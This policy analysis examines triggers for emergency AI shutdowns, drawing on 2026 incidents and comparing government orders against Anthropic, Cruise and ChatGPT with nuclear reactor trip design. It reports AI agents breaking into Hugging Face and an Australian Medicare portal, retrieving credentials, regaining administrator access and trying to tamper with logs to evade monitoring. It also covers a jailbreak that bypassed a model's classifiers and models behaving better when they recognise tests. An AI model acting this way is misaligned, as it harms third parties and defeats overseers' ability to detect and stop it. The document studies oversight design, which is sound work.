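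Stopping the models took longer than finding them. OpenAI halted the running evaluations on 20 July. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that involved the family of research models behind the attack. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the main research model and its derivatives. On 29 July, nine days after the first stop, it shut down one more version, which it had found in the meantime. A switch that works in 35 seconds would shorten this process only if someone had a complete list of what to switch off.

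Most of this chronology comes from OpenAI. The main independent check is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, for which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days on behalf of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved and that some of their efforts included trying to tamper with logs. A trigger that relies on records the agents can alter could therefore miss the activity it is meant to detect.

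According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their investigation therefore missed the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, and with them the two decisions that matter most for the choice of trigger. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent inquiries into the root causes of such incidents. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. An official considering an emergency stop could not wait for either, but the decision to restart could depend on the narrower inquiry, or even on the full one.

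### The Medicare portal

In June an experimental OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines when it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The first reports dated the breach to 18 June, but according to the government documents, it happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time. Both dates can be right, because it was still 18 June in California. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. The gap is 83 days if both dates are Australian.

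Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident no later than 12 August, 54 days after the breach, during a review of past activity that followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI emailed the agency 29 days after that date, and the government took the remaining five days to act. The email went to a mailbox meant for tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. After a weekend, they began to check whether the claim was true. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, at 5.26 p.m., and had the portal offline by 6 p.m.

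The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email. The institute heard only after someone in a minister's office asked whether the agency had involved it. If the institute had had the power to order a shutdown, it would have been among the last to learn that one might be needed.

By then a shutdown would have done very little to limit the harm, and the main reason left for stopping the model was to prevent a repeat. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had kept its access to the portal, and that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

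An official relying on the first notice would also have had the wrong facts. OpenAI's email of 10 September said its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. Its later public statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved, as relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI apologised for its handling of the matter in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Developers' first reports are likely to be incomplete even when they are honest, so recipients should expect the estimate of the loss to change.

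Before the breach, the agent had tried and failed to obtain non-public data from another Australian health body, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said blocks on the portal had also turned it away. These refusals were the only possible warning, and few officials could have reacted to them before dawn. Software could have suspended the agent's session after a certain number of refusals, and a false alarm would have interrupted only one research task. But someone would have had to install that software, and the government's systems did not detect even the breach. Albanese promised that the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

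Australia has since accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. One would require AI incidents to be reported within a fixed time, which the government has not yet set. A deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident could have removed most of the 29 days, but none of the 54 before them. Shortening those 54 days would have required someone at OpenAI, or an outsider with access to its records, to examine the agent's activity in June. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said the time between the detection of a software weakness and its exploitation had fallen from two and a half years to about ten hours. If he is right, even a 24-hour reporting deadline would often be too long for an emergency stop.

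### Why a test result is not a base rate

An official can't use these dates to work out the base rate she needs to interpret an alarm. One published rate comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, which occurred in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8 per cent. If the official used this figure instead of one emergency in 1,000 days, she would conclude that 89 per cent of her monitor's alarms were real, rather than 9 per cent, and would shut systems down at once.

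The small sample matters less than the mismatch between what the institute measured and what the official needs to know. If the runs were independent, the true rate under the same conditions would probably lie between 5 and 14 per cent, and even 5 per cent would lead her to the same decision. But she needs the number of emergencies per day among the systems she watches. The institute counted unsanctioned actions per run, which may fall far short of emergencies, and its testers chose the task, the tools and the safeguards. A model has more reason to go outside its limits when it cannot finish its task otherwise, which is rarely the case for an agent matching invoices. Safeguards can differ too. OpenAI ran its agents at Hugging Face with some switched off because it wanted to measure the most they could do.

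The institute's rate can't be applied to OpenAI's review of past activity, which covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as quoted by Information Age. The institute measured its rate in a setting where every run offered the opportunity for an unsanctioned action on the live internet, but OpenAI intended some of its training and evaluation work to run without internet access or tools. Applying the rate anyway would imply 82 million runs with such an action in every billion.

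The 8 per cent figure could also be too low. Agents in ordinary use may run for weeks, while a test run may end within hours, and a model that recognises a test might behave better during it. Without knowing how the opportunities to misbehave in tests compare with those in ordinary use, nobody can say whether the figure is too high or too low for a given use.

The 122 runs would be more useful for testing a monitor. If a monitor read the records of all 122, the share of the ten bad runs it flagged would estimate its detection rate. The estimate would be rough with only ten cases, but it would not depend on how common such runs are elsewhere.

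### The November outages

Investigators knew that AI agents had carried out the attack at Hugging Face, but in November 2026 American officials faced a series of failures without knowing whether AI was involved. *Tech outage wave reaches US government, Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026) reports that Microsoft's email failed on Thursday 12 November. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights nationwide for four and a half hours, the longest such stop since the attacks of September 2001. United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase had software failures on Monday, and Apple and an internal National Security Agency network had failures on Tuesday.

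Security officials told Congress on 18 November that the outages were separate and not malicious (The Straits Times, *‘Malicious’ activity not behind US tech outages, say security officials*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, attributed them to maintenance and technical changes.

If the law had contained an automatic trigger that suspended the most powerful AI models whenever critical systems failed in unusual numbers, the trigger's effect would have depended on which failures it counted. A team under Rob Karas, an official at the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, compared network outages that week with those of the previous 52 weeks and found only a slight rise, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). A trigger that counted all outages would therefore probably not have fired. A trigger that counted only failures at major institutions could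 have fired by the Monday. It would then have suspended AI models partly because of a halt to flights that officials blame on cable work at an FAA facility in Arkansas, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*.

Such a suspension could have made matters worse. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) cites two unnamed people familiar with the matter who linked most of the outages to a rush to repair security weaknesses with AI. If so, turning off the models would have taken away a tool engineers were using for those repairs and left the weaknesses open for longer.

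An official with discretion would have had to make sense of statements that seemed to conflict. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) describes a 16 November interview in which Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he was 98 per cent certain that the country was not under cyberattack, but also passed on a technology expert's opinion that AI was behind the failures. Both could be true, because people say AI caused an outage when describing quite different events. If an agent had attacked the systems, shutting it down would stop the attack. If an AI tool had written faulty changes, a shutdown would prevent further ones but leave the faulty software in place. If engineers had broken old systems by repairing them too quickly, shutting down the AI that found the weaknesses would not restore any service.

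Mullin's 98 per cent would not have justified throttling a model, even though it leaves a 2 per cent chance of an attack, well above the 0.1 per cent at which throttling became worthwhile in the earlier example. His estimate covered only hostile attackers, not an AI agent acting without anyone's instruction. The rule also depends on the share of the loss that a particular measure would avert, and with no suspect model, there was no reason to think that throttling any given model would avert anything.

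Several experts doubted the official account. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), T.J. Marlin, who runs the technology company Guardrail Technologies, called pure coincidence statistically improbable and suspected a shared factor, such as a common supplier or update. Herbert Lin of Stanford thought a common agent very unlikely but could not rule it out. The failures could still have been technically separate if the shared factor was pressure to repair many systems at once, as Senator Mark Warner also suggested. Karas's figures rose only slightly, so the number of failures may instead have been nearly normal, with an unusually large share hitting well-known institutions. In either case, the cluster was weak evidence that an AI agent was involved.

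Before ordering a stop, the official would have needed the affected organisations' records of recent changes. She would also have needed evidence connecting the failures to a particular model, such as the stolen credentials that linked OpenAI to the Hugging Face attack, and some reason to think the model was still doing harm. Mullin's intelligence contacts had looked for suspicious traffic and found none. A fuller answer would take too long in an emergency. Senator Chuck Schumer asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official explanation and report by 1 December, 13 days after his request.

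### Astra and the capability trigger

A capability trigger avoids the attribution problem, because the testers know which model they are testing. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the higher of the company's two thresholds. On 1 September, it classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical. The 25 days between the announcements were far longer than the 13 hours the agents needed at Hugging Face.

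The two findings require different amounts of evidence. "Cannot rule out" applies whenever tests fail to show that a model is below the threshold, even if the results are inconclusive. To name a model Critical, OpenAI needs positive evidence that it has crossed the threshold. OpenAI tightened its security controls at the weaker finding, so it did not have to wait for conclusive results. A complete halt would be harder to justify on the same evidence, since inconclusive tests would then be enough to stop a harmless model.

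Third parties had the 25 days of warning only because OpenAI announced the first finding. If it had waited until it was certain, they would have had no notice before 1 September. To set off a capability trigger itself, an outside authority would need the developer's interim results or the ability to run its own tests.

Running those tests is itself risky. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a capability evaluation, the kind of test that supplies the evidence for such a trigger. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage, so a rule requiring tests only before a public launch would not have covered it.

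Incidents can be evidence of capability. On 19 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on another internal model regained administrator access to one of the company's own services. That model belonged to the same family as Astra but differed in the final stages of its training. The incident showed what a model closely related to Astra could do, although it did not prove that Astra would do the same. It came 19 days before OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. An authority that had learned of the incident in July could have asked for tests of the whole family then, without waiting for the next model to be ready for release.

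## Cases in which governments have stopped an AI service

There is no public record of a government ordering OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to shut down a model after the breaches of 2026. The US government had ordered one such shutdown in June, before any of those breaches became public, because of a report about what a new Anthropic model could do. Two orders from 2023 are comparable: California's suspension of the driverless taxis run by Cruise, a General Motors company, and the Italian data protection authority's order on ChatGPT. Officials used their own judgement in all three cases. There are no reports of a third party using an automatic trigger to shut down a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time).

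### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. The public version, Fable 5, had classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that block requests that look dangerous. Within days, researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that got past those safeguards).

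*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traced how the finding reached the government. Amazon told Anthropic about it promptly. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about another matter, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models worried him. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

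On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. Washington time the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without further details. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the problem was limited and specific. The company left the models running. The formal order, which arrived at 5.21 p.m., required Anthropic to get a licence from the Commerce Department before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

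The worldwide effect was intended. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei realised that the order meant taking the models down and called the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that night, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal.

The government therefore took about a day to decide, and Anthropic took less than five hours to comply. More than four hours of that day passed between the government's informal demand at 1 p.m. and its order, while Anthropic, an unwilling intervention owner, disputed the evidence. This delay was almost as long as the time Anthropic took to carry out the shutdown.

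### A power without a standard

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. Such a letter lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, tell a single company that it needs a licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation. He cited two powers, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. The first covers exports to the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. His stated reason matched the first power: officials feared that military intelligence users in those countries could deploy the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports.

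The law firm Mayer Brown thinks that what the public already knew about the models' hacking abilities gave this fear some basis. But its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to require a licence on those grounds for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) accepts that the government had a plausible legal power but objects that no standard governed its use. He calls the letter "standardless" and wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off. Because no test had been published, Anthropic could not have known beforehand how serious a jailbreak would have to be for it to lose a model, and nobody can now check whether officials applied the right test.

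Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, gave the government's answer at a House hearing in July. He said that, unlike licence applications, "is informed" letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, S&P Global (2026) reports. He denied that the order was based on a phone call, saying the government had done its own evaluation of the risk and based the order on that. He also doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security."

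Skipping a review by three departments makes sense in an emergency, when the harm could happen before the review ends. It is harder to defend for a stop that lasted about 18 days, since the departments could have reviewed the order after it took effect. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) raised a related issue on 18 June, asking whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act sets for controls on emerging technology.

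It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. BIS treats the release of technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But a user of Fable 5 sees its answers, not its weights (the numbers that make up the model), and BIS has classed cloud computing as a service outside its rules. According to Harvard Law Review, Commerce could reply that a competitor who collects enough answers can train a similar model on them.

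No court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel it on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that the company dropped the case once access returned. Anthropic separately challenged the Pentagon's decision earlier in the year to blacklist it as a supply-chain risk. That case took months, and Anthropic won in late August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). A shutdown of under three weeks can therefore cause harm and end before a judge considers whether it was lawful.

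### Who lost access

The order's stated target was foreign military intelligence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company was already blocking users in adversary countries, so most of the people who lost access under the order were Americans or lived in countries friendly to the United States. A determined adversary could have got around the existing blocks by disguising its location, and the order may have stopped some users who did this, but nobody has published evidence of any.

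Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access. Rozenshtein points out that such a ban can lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that prompted it.

The sudden loss of the models also harmed security by weakening allies' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Over 60 American cybersecurity experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the control, as The Stack reports. The cost c of stopping a tool that defenders use therefore includes attacks that they would otherwise have prevented. Politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands responded by calling access to frontier models critical infrastructure over which they needed more control, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Anthropic's older models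 kept running throughout, so most customers still had an alternative.

### How service resumed

Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and Anthropic had to learn the restart condition through negotiation. It had senior engineers in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, although many security experts told Herrera and Nolan that every current model can be jailbroken in some way. If the experts are right, no current model could meet that condition, and the pause would become a ban.

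The government accepted less than it had wanted. According to the official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic first offered changes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, and the National Security Agency (NSA) considered inadequate. The company then trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also refuses harmless requests more often during routine coding, which is a small but permanent drawback of the restart.

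On 26 June Commerce allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it came back first because it had few users and the government could vet them by name. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on release protocols for "Mythos, Fable, and future models" (quoted in Outlook Business, *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, 2026). According to Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce may reimpose the controls if the company breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

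Those terms cover much more than one jailbreak. The government had stopped two models and gained a say in the release of later ones. Its actions also affected other companies. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the White House's request. Kessler told the House committee that developers now know BIS has tools to restrict their models if they do not cooperate.

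### Was the order to Anthropic justified?

Anthropic later tested other models on the material in Amazon's report. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same software flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. If these results are right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have got the same help elsewhere. In that case, the shutdown prevented almost none of the damage an attack would have caused, and it did more harm than good however likely an attack was.

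Anthropic has an interest in this result. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report because Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with the findings. She thought the researchers had asked the model what ordinary defenders would ask.

The government's supporters described the danger very differently. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Officials also told Axios that no other company's models were as capable as Mythos. Their claim suggests a better argument than the one based on Amazon's jailbreak. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a jailbreak that removed all of Fable's safeguards would give the public the abilities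 that Anthropic had reserved for trusted partners. Weaker models could reproduce one narrow finding, but that is little evidence about the risk from a full jailbreak.

However, a single narrow bypass is only modest evidence that a broad one is near. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before launch without finding a broad bypass. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. This is consistent with CAISI's rejection of the first fixes if the testers thought the safeguards were strong overall but still wanted the gap closed. In that case, a deadline of a few weeks would have met their concern with far less disruption. Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw, and the eventual fix took about two weeks.

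On the public evidence, the order looks like a false alarm, but the government has not published its evaluation and may have known something that would change this judgement. Its motives are also unclear. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, which fits a long-standing worry about the models. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, so a grudge may also have played a part. A published standard would make the balance of motives matter less, because outsiders could check whether the facts met it.

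### Cruise in California

California suspended Cruise after an accident in San Francisco that injured a pedestrian. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck her and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her beneath it and dragged her about 20 feet.

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) met Cruise the next day. The DMV later said that the video it saw at that meeting ended with the first stop, that it learned of the dragging from another agency, and that it received the full footage on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. On 24 October the DMV suspended the company's permits for driverless testing and for carrying the public, with immediate effect. It relied on state regulations that allow suspension when vehicles are unsafe for public operation or when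 a manufacturer misrepresents safety information.

The DMV acted 22 days after the crash and 11 days after it had the full video. Until then, Cruise's taxis kept driving with software that could have done the same thing again. But the DMV had good evidence by the time it acted, and its narrow order still let Cruise test cars in California with a safety driver at the wheel. Two days later, the company went further than the order and halted its driverless cars across the country.

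The DMV had already tried a milder measure in August 2023, when it had Cruise halve its fleet after one of the taxis collided with a fire engine. That reduced the number of cars that could cause an accident, but it did not fix the fault that led one of them to drag the pedestrian.

The DMV gave Cruise a list of steps for applying to get its permits back but set no date. Cruise never regained them for driverless cars, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024. The suspension looks right in hindsight. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct the software that had made the taxi pull over, so the danger was real. If anything, the DMV acted late, partly because part of the video was missing.

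### ChatGPT in Italy

The Italian order concerned privacy rather than catastrophic risk. On 20 March 2023 a software bug exposed the titles of some ChatGPT users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Besides the leak, it objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data and did not verify users' ages. The authority's president signed the order alone as an urgent measure, using regulators' power under European data protection law to limit processing temporarily.

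OpenAI complied by blocking access from Italy and did not have to disconnect users elsewhere. The order applied to people in Italy regardless of nationality, and an online service can estimate its users' locations far more easily than it can learn their nationalities. The block was imperfect because people could disguise their location.

On 11 April, the Garante listed what OpenAI had to do before ChatGPT could return. The company had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask users to confirm their age. Measures that would take longer, such as a full age verification system, had later deadlines. ChatGPT came back on 28 April.

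Whether the Garante's order was right depends on which of its reasons one considers. OpenAI had fixed the bug before the Garante acted, so stopping the service did nothing about the leak. The other objections concerned continuing practices, and OpenAI changed some of them within a month, perhaps sooner than it would have with the service still running. A regulator could have sought the same changes by setting a deadline and threatening a fine, with less disruption for Italian users.

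### Comparing the three orders

| | Anthropic, 2026 | Cruise, 2023 | ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Report of a jailbreak | A crash and a disputed account of it | A data leak and suspected breaches of privacy law |
| Time from first evidence to order | About 1 day | 22 days | 10 days |
| What stopped | Two models, worldwide | Driverless cars in California | The service in Italy |
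| Restart conditions | Settled in negotiation | Steps given by the DMV | List published after 12 days |
| Length of the stop | About 18 days | Permanent | About 4 weeks |

The fastest order rested on the weakest public evidence and reached furthest beyond its target. Three cases are too few to show that haste causes overreach, and the June order was broad mainly because Commerce defined the banned users by nationality. If it had defined them by country, Anthropic could have complied much as OpenAI did in Italy. An official could avoid that mistake by calling the intervention owner before signing to ask which users it can separate, though Lutnick seems to have wanted the models offline for everyone.

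The stops lasted much longer than it took to decide on them, even in the two cases where service resumed. OpenAI knew from 11 April what it had to do, but Anthropic spent part of its 18 days finding out. Setting the conditions for resuming service before an emergency would save most of that time. It would also discourage officials from adding demands once a company is losing money every day, as may have happened with the commitments on Anthropic's future models. The statutory proposals discussed later try to set some of these conditions in advance.

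These three cases cannot be used to estimate an error rate for discretionary triggers, since they were included only because an official ordered a stop. An estimate of how often officials shut down a harmless system or leave a dangerous one running would also have to count the warnings they received and set aside, which seldom become public. Judging even a known order may require evidence that the government keeps secret.

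None of the three systems acted to prevent its own shutdown either. Each order went to a company with an office, lawyers and a business to protect, and the company obeyed. In June, about a day passed between the first warning and the stop. An order on that timetable would have come too late against the agents at Hugging Face, which needed less than 13 hours.

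## Automatic shutdown in reactors, process plants and rockets

A reactor, a chemical plant or a rocket can go from a first fault to a disaster in minutes or seconds, far less time than the agents at Hugging Face left for a response. Engineers therefore automate many shutdowns. A shutdown has to be automatic if an operator could not reliably notice the fault, understand it and act before it causes harm.

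The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took up this comparison in 1978. At the time, according to NRC's *Item B-17*, reactors relied on operators to respond to some emergencies by hand. After a pipe broke, for example, staff at some plants had to switch the emergency cooling between modes, and the time available depended on the size of the break. The American Nuclear Society's standard *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) set time tests for such tasks. Designers could leave a task to an operator if it passed, but otherwise had to automate it or redesign the system. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), gives methods for calculating, validating and tracking the time each manual action requires.

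### How a reactor trips

A trip, or scram, is a sudden shutdown of a reactor, usually by rapid insertion of its control rods. NRC's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* uses the term for shutdowns that operators start as well as for automatic ones. NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text for a common American design, describes what happens when the pressure in the cooling system rises too far:

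1. Four sensors measure the pressure. Each belongs to a separate channel with its own power supply.
2. In each channel, an electronic switch called a bistable compares the reading with a fixed limit, which is 2,385 pounds per square inch in the manual's example. When the reading reaches the limit, the bistable's output drops to zero.
3. The loss of that output opens a contact in each of two independent logic circuits, called trains. One open contact has no further effect. When a second channel also registers high pressure, each train cuts the current to a coil that holds a circuit breaker closed.
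4. The breakers open. They are wired in series, so either one can cut the power to the mechanisms that hold up the control rods.
5. The rods fall into the core under their own weight.

None of these steps requires a person to act. People use their judgement beforehand, when the plant's owner sets the limit in its safety analysis and the NRC attaches that limit to the operating licence.

The trip signal is a loss of current, so a cut wire or a dead power supply pushes the system towards a trip instead of disabling it. OpenAI's Control Room follows the same principle by refusing requests whenever the service is down. The Westinghouse design also separates the protection system from the control system that runs the reactor. The control system reads some of the same sensors, but only through amplifiers that pass signals in one direction, so a fault there can't disturb the protection system. An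 AI monitor lacks this isolation if it relies on logs that agents can alter, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to alter logs.

### The operator's own switch

Operators can also trip the reactor with either of two manual switches, each of which acts on both trains. The operators and the automatic system can each trip the reactor independently.

Eide, Calley and colleagues (1999), in *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Unavailability, 1984*, used records from 53 American reactors between 1984 and 1995 to estimate how often the automatic trip would fail when needed. They estimated about one failure in 45,000 demands, or about one in 185,000 with the manual switch as a backup.

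Roughly four-fifths of that improvement came from the logic trains, whose contribution to the risk fell by a factor of 100 because the manual signal bypasses a pair of electronic cards in them. The breakers' and rods' contribution did not fall, because a manual trip needs them too. The sensor channels' contribution fell only by half, presumably because operators whose instruments have failed are less likely to realise that they should act. Similarly, an official who backs up an AI monitor adds the most protection if some of her evidence comes from outside the monitor and her order reaches the system by a separate route.

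Operators can be allowed to start a shutdown without being allowed to cancel one. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation to its inspectors, says that operators should be able to start a safety system before the automatic trigger does. But during the first half hour, they should not be able to disable or weaken a system that is working correctly while the signal for it persists. This restriction is meant to prevent errors like the one at Three Mile Island in 1979, when emergency cooling pumps started automatically, but operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the flow, and part of the core melted.

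A third party could adopt the same arrangement by letting a developer's staff stop a system at any time but not override an automatic stop. The ban on overriding suits a reactor, where agreement among several sensors leaves little doubt about the pressure. If nine in ten of an AI monitor's alarms were false, as in the earlier example, the ban would mostly prolong unnecessary stops. A better rule would let staff lift the stop once someone outside the developer had seen the evidence and agreed.

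### Thirty minutes before relying on a person

ONR expects automatic protection against any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes. The designer must show that the plant would stay safe for that long without help from its operators. The 30 minutes begin when the operators receive an indication that the plant needs a safety system. An association of western European regulators counts from the fault itself, which is earlier. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests giving operators at least 30 minutes to act in the control room and 60 minutes to act elsewhere in the plant.

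ONR describes the half hour as a design principle, and it is not based on measurements of how quickly operators work. The reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an emergency begins, when they are under stress and have many alarms to interpret. Designers must assume that operators need at least 30 minutes to be ready, or longer if analysis shows they need it. If operators could be ready sooner, the difference serves as a safety margin.

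A designer who applied ONR's principle to the invoice agent would have to speed up the monitor or the delivery of the shutdown order, or automate the stop. The shutdown came ten minutes late, so in theory the official could have met the deadline by deciding in less than 20 minutes instead of 30, but under the principle the designer could not count on a faster decision.

OpenAI allows a person at most 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, whereas nuclear designers treat 30 minutes as the least time they must allow. In a fast emergency, OpenAI's limit could leave a tired engineer with less time than a reactor designer would consider safe. Automatically pausing the activity during those 30 minutes would satisfy both principles.

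ONR accepts shorter times for simple tasks. A crane driver who hears an alarm is already handling the load, has few possible faults to consider and always responds by stopping the crane. An engineer supervising a single AI test might meet those conditions, but the official on night duty does not, because she has to consider several explanations for the alarm, choose between several measures and act without control over the machines.

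The half-hour rule also covers only the faults that designers planned for. In worse accidents, operators may have to act sooner. ONR tells inspectors to treat claims about operators' early actions in these accidents with considerable caution, because operators can practise for them only in exercises and limited simulations. Most AI emergencies would fall into this category today, because no developer or regulator has a tested list of the faults to expect.

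### How often reactors trip

American reactors tripped 779 times between January 2011 and November 2026, according to *Operating Reactor Scrams* on NukeWorker, an industry website that compiles NRC data. Automatic protection systems started 464 of those trips. Operators started the other 315, or 40 per cent, even though the industry has highly developed automatic triggers.

The annual number of trips peaked at 69 in 2013 and has averaged 41 over the last five full years, or roughly one trip every 2.3 years for each of the country's about 94 reactors. Part of the fall may reflect fewer disturbances. Idaho National Laboratory's *Initiating Event Rates* (2023) found that general transients, the ordinary upsets that can lead to a trip, declined significantly between 2013 and 2022 at pressurised-water reactors, the more common of the two American types.

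After a trip, a reactor takes about 11 days on average to return to 95 per cent of full power. Forty-one trips a year therefore take up about 450 reactor-days, or 1.3 per cent of the fleet's time. The lost output is somewhat less, since a reactor generates some power during its return to full power. The industry accepts these losses and a very low threshold for a trip because a melted core would do far more damage.

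The counts of automatic and manual trips don't distinguish spurious trips from necessary ones. NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, published in June 2026, attributes 19 of about 340 unexpected trips between 2016 and 2023 to failures of digital equipment. Some of those trips were probably necessary, since the protection system should stop a reactor if a failed digital controller starves it of water. Older research reviewed in the study traced most spurious trips in digital systems to electromagnetic interference, with human error also a significant cause.

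The total sets an upper limit on the rate of spurious trips. If every recent trip had been spurious, a reactor would have had one only every 2.3 years. An AI monitor that stopped its system at every alarm, with one false alarm a month, would cause spurious shutdowns nearly thirty times as often.

Engineers can also prevent automatic shutdowns by adding a milder response. When one of the pumps that feed water to a reactor fails, the plant may be unable to run at full power. INL's *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience* suggests a control system that would then lower the power automatically, which could avoid a full shutdown.

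### Process plants and the price of reliability

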